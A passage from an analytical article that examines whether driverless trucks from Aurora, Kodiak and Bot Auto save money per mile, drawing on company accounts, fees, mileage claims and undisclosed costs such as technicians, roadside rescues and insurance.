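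The saving also depends on what the fee covers. It is unclear from Aurora's published descriptions whether the carrier pays separately for the sensors and computers, or who pays the technicians. The table applies the earlier cost assumptions to a 600-mile route, with equipment that costs $160,000 and lasts a million miles, the design life of Aurora's current hardware.

| What the carrier pays for besides the 85-cent fee | Saving per mile |
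|---|---|
| Nothing | $0.18 |
| Extra cost of local driving at each end | $0.08 |
| Automation equipment | $0.02 |
| Technicians' time | None |
| All three | −$0.26 |

Fuel savings, lower recruitment costs and cheaper use of the truck could be worth about another 16 to 18 cents a mile. A carrier that paid for all three items would still lose money compared with employing a driver, unless the truck also earned more by running longer.

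When asked on the July call why customers were signing up, Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, emphasized extra capacity and better use of trucks over lower driver costs. This is consistent with Aurora's pricing, since the fee alone leaves customers a modest saving.

### What the accounts include

Aurora's revenue was about $3 million in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1 million a year earlier, and its loss was $234 million, according to RTTNews' *Aurora Innovation, Inc. Q3 Loss Widens* (2026). At $2 a mile, that revenue would represent about 1.5 million miles, which makes the loss $156 a mile. Most of Aurora's spending goes on developing the system, so this figure is almost useless for estimating the cost of running another truck.

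The company's results for the first two quarters show the difference. The figures below exclude pay in shares. The first column comes from Aurora's *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026) and the second from the July call.

| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1 million | $2 million |
| Cost of revenue | $6 million | $7 million |
| Research and development | $159 million | $164 million |
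| Sales and administration | $34 million | $37 million |

Cost of revenue, the direct cost of providing the service, is the closest of these lines to a running cost. It rose by about a sixth between the quarters while revenue doubled, which would be encouraging if it continued. But Aurora rounds to the nearest million, so the second-quarter cost could have been from 2.6 to 5 times revenue.

Development spending should not count towards the cost of each mile, since writing and testing the software costs about the same for 20 trucks as for 2,000, but Aurora still has to recover it eventually. At the rate of the first two quarters, Aurora spends about $646 million a year on research and development. Even if it kept the whole 85-cent fee per mile, it would need 760 million miles a year to cover that, or about 3,400 trucks driving 225,000 miles each.

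Kodiak reported third-quarter revenue of about $3.0 million and truck and freight operations costs of $11.5 million, or $3.83 per dollar of revenue. Those costs are not comparable with Aurora's $234 million loss, which includes research and administration.

Neither Aurora nor Kodiak lists the cost of supervision separately in its accounts. Aurora's quarterly statements do not show how much it spends on remote assistants, roadside technicians or observers. Kodiak had customers' trucks running with no one in the cab in the Permian Basin and its own trucks running on highways with safety drivers, so a single total for operations cannot show what either arrangement costs.

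Aurora's revenue also comes mostly from supervised trucks. By the end of April 2026 it had driven more than 5.3 million commercial miles, but only about 370,000 driverless miles. The 1.5 million miles implied by its third-quarter revenue are also far more than the roughly 60,000 driverless miles it added between the end of June and early October. Its accounts therefore mainly cover automated trucks with a safety driver at the wheel.

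In July, Aurora expected revenue of $14 million to $16 million for the year. It took in about $6 million in the first three quarters, so it would need at least $8 million in the fourth to meet that forecast, or 4 million miles at $2 a mile. *Aurora Innovation Aktie* (2026), a German investors' article from December, reports just over 20 driverless trucks built or in the fleet. Twenty trucks each driving 225,000 miles a year would cover 1.1 million miles in a quarter, so most of the revenue would again have to come from supervised trucks.

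### Bot Auto's $1.89 a mile

Bot Auto says that its first commercial load without a safety driver cost $1.89 a mile, compared with $2.26 for an ordinary truck, a difference of $85 over the 230-mile trip. Axios reports that the load earned the equivalent of $2.70 a mile, or $621, which would leave $186 after costs.

Bot Auto compared its truck with an earlier ATRI national average of $2.26, not with a conventional truck on the same route. Axios lists the costs that shipping companies usually count, including truck payments, insurance, fuel, maintenance, wages and tolls. It does not give Bot Auto's breakdown or say whether the $1.89 includes remote staff, technicians or the automation equipment.

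Each of those omissions could be larger than the claimed saving of 37 cents. For example, at the $40 an hour assumed earlier, the stated cost would be about 65 cents a mile too low if a remote employee watched only this truck but the company counted only a tenth of that person's time.

Even with a complete list of costs, the cost per mile would depend on the mileage assumed. Suppose a $200,000 tractor carries $137,500 of automation equipment, the middle of the range Axios gives, and the company spreads both costs over five years. Together they come to 42 cents a mile if the truck drives 160,000 miles a year and 78 cents if it drives 86,000. The 36-cent difference is almost equal to the whole saving. A lightly used truck might last longer than five years, which would reduce the difference.

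The cost of a single trip also cannot include a fair share of rare expenses. Xue and colleagues estimate that a rescue costs $1,620, which would cancel the saving from 19 such trips. A one-way cost also doesn't show whether the truck carried a load on the way back. If it returned empty at $1.89 a mile, the round trip would cost $869, well above the $621 it earned.

Bot Auto claims a cost below the national average for a successful trip. To show that driverless trucks are cheaper on this route, the company would have to publish several months of costs, covering every truck, empty mile and breakdown.

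### How far the trucks really drive

In its first-quarter letter, Aurora reported that its driverless trucks for the carrier Werner averaged more than 4,000 miles a week, which it converted to more than 225,000 miles a year per truck. The annual figure implies a weekly average of about 4,330 miles.

Few trucks can have driven at that rate for long. Aurora passed 370,000 driverless miles in April and had almost 440,000 by the end of June. Two trucks each covering 4,000 miles a week would have driven the extra 70,000 miles in about nine weeks. Over the following 14 weeks, the entire driverless fleet added 60,000 miles, or about 4,300 a week, which is roughly what Aurora reported for one Werner truck.

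Aurora attributed the first-quarter growth to strong use of a "leaner active fleet". Its *4Q25 Shareholder Letter* says that Aurora expanded its driverless operations to 10 trucks in December 2025, then cut the number in early 2026 to free trucks for testing new routes and to prepare for its next fleet. Concentrating freight on a few trucks is a sensible way to test how intensively they can be used, but a large fleet would also need enough loads to keep every truck moving.

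The Werner figures predate the International trucks, so observers were probably still aboard. At 55 mph, driving 4,330 miles a week takes 79 hours, which is too long for one observer to cover comfortably. Aurora would have had to change observers along the way or between trips, and pay for all those hours. The mileage is evidence that the truck can run for long periods, but not that an empty cab made this affordable.

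Weather can also cut mileage. In 2025, bad weather limited Aurora's driverless operations in Texas roughly 40 percent of the time, according to its announcement *Aurora Triples Driverless Network to 10 Routes*. If a truck capable of 225,000 miles a year had to stop for all that time, it would drive 135,000 miles. Aurora has since validated driving in rain, fog and heavy wind, and in July it still planned to add light snow and cold weather.

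Trucks on longer trips have to refuel on the way. Aurora is testing a system in which the truck drives itself to the pump and truck-stop staff fill the tank, though so far a person supervises the process. The carrier would pay for a few minutes of staff time instead of a driver's full shift, but a truck arriving at a busy stop might have to wait. Carriers also need spare trucks to cover for those under repair, which lowers the fleet's average mileage. With one spare for every ten working trucks, 225,000 miles per working truck becomes about 205,000 per truck owned.

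### Fixed costs at 225,000 miles

Every $10,000 a year in fixed costs, such as parking or annual licenses, adds 11.6 cents a mile for a truck that drives ATRI's average of 85,991 miles a year, and 4.4 cents a mile for one that drives 225,000. Driving more miles saves less per mile on equipment that wears out with use.

The next table shows the combined cost of a $187,999 truck and $160,000 of automation equipment. The middle column spreads the cost over five years regardless of mileage. In the last column, the truck is replaced after 800,000 miles and the equipment after a million, or after five years if that comes first. Neither column includes repairs, interest or resale value.

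| Miles per year | Five-year life, ignoring wear | Replaced when worn out |
|---|---|---|
| 85,991 | $0.81 per mile | $0.81 per mile |
| 156,000 | $0.45 per mile | $0.45 per mile |
| 225,000 | $0.31 per mile | $0.39 per mile |

Driving a truck 225,000 miles a year instead of 156,000 appears to save 14 cents a mile, but wear reduces the saving to about 5 cents. At the higher mileage, the truck would reach 800,000 miles in just over three and a half years.

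The middle row shows the mileage of a heavily used human-driven truck in Aurora's own example. VnExpress' *Aurora mở rộng tuyến xe tải tự hành đến Texas*, drawing on FreightWaves, gives the comparison for the 1,000-mile route between Fort Worth and Phoenix. A human driver completes three trips a week, or 156,000 miles a year, and Aurora's system completes eight trips a week. The Werner trucks' reported rate is 2.6 times ATRI's average, but only 1.4 times that of this human driver.

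To make eight trips a week, a truck would have to average nearly 48 mph around the clock, including stops for fuel, inspections and trailer changes. At a driving speed of 55 mph, that leaves less than three hours per trip for all other work. No reported Aurora mileage comes close to 8,000 miles a week for one truck.

Profit in this example depends heavily on reaching that mileage. VnExpress reports weekly revenue of $16,400, or $2.05 a mile, and a profit margin of about 10 percent, compared with 3 percent for an ordinary truck. At the same rate per mile, weekly profit would be $1,640 for the automated truck and about $185 for the ordinary one. This is consistent with the "several-fold higher profit per truck" that Aurora's *3Q25 Shareholder Letter* describes as possible.

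The automated truck's cost per mile is only about 14 cents lower in this example, and most of the extra profit comes from driving more miles. At 4,330 miles a week, the same profit per mile would yield $888 a week, but the actual profit would be lower because the fixed costs would be spread over fewer miles.

### Orders for trucks not yet delivered

Hirschbach, a carrier that already uses Aurora's freight service, has signed a memorandum of understanding to own and operate 500 trucks with Aurora's system, to be delivered in 2027 and 2028. Aurora said in May that it hoped to finalize the agreement by the end of 2026. If each truck drove 225,000 miles a year and Aurora received 85 cents a mile, the trucks would bring it about $96 million a year. Aurora expects the agreement to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over several years.

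At the end of October, Charger Logistics signed a non-binding letter of intent for up to 500 more trucks on similar terms. Volvo, which will sell its own freight service using Aurora's system, plans to have more than 300 driverless trucks by the end of 2027.

Agreements of this size suggest that carriers find the proposed price worth pursuing. They don't show that the trucks have saved anyone money, since neither carrier has yet run a large fleet at its own expense. If a carrier renewed after a year of paying the fee, technicians and insurance, that would be stronger evidence of savings.

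### What the companies have not disclosed

On the July call, an analyst asked Aurora what remote assistance and on-site support would cost over the next 12 to 18 months. Urmson said the company was seeing "positive trends" but gave no figures. The finance chief, David Maday, said, without giving numbers, that Aurora gets very good insurance rates per truck because of its safety performance, and acknowledged that its record is still limited.

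Under the second contract, Aurora would insure only the automated driver, and the carrier would have to cover other risks. The carrier therefore needs to know its own premium as well as Aurora's. It also needs to know how the two insurers would divide a claim if, for example, poorly maintained brakes and a late decision by the automated driver both contributed to a crash.

The table shows how much four undisclosed figures could matter. The ranges are illustrative and based on the earlier cost and staffing examples for a fleet of 200 trucks.

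| Undisclosed figure | Favorable case | Unfavorable case | Cost per mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance requests | One per 1,000 miles | One per 100 miles | 1 to 4 cents |
| Technician time per truck | 0.9 hours a day | 1.8 hours a day | 9 to 18 cents |
| Roadside rescues | One per 100,000 miles | One per 10,000 miles | 2 to 16 cents |
| Insurance premium | 40% below average | 30% above average | 6 to 14 cents |

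Together, the unfavorable cases cost about 34 cents a mile more than the favorable ones, nearly twice the 18 cents that an 85-cent fee leaves the carrier. Roadside rescues and technicians' time account for more than two-thirds of the difference. Requests for remote assistance account for the smallest part, although senators and regulators ask about them most.

To be useful, these figures would have to cover every truck, including spares and trucks under repair, for at least several months. They would also have to separate trips by whether the cab held a safety driver, an observer or no one. Otherwise a company could report few roadside calls because the person in the cab had dealt with the problem.
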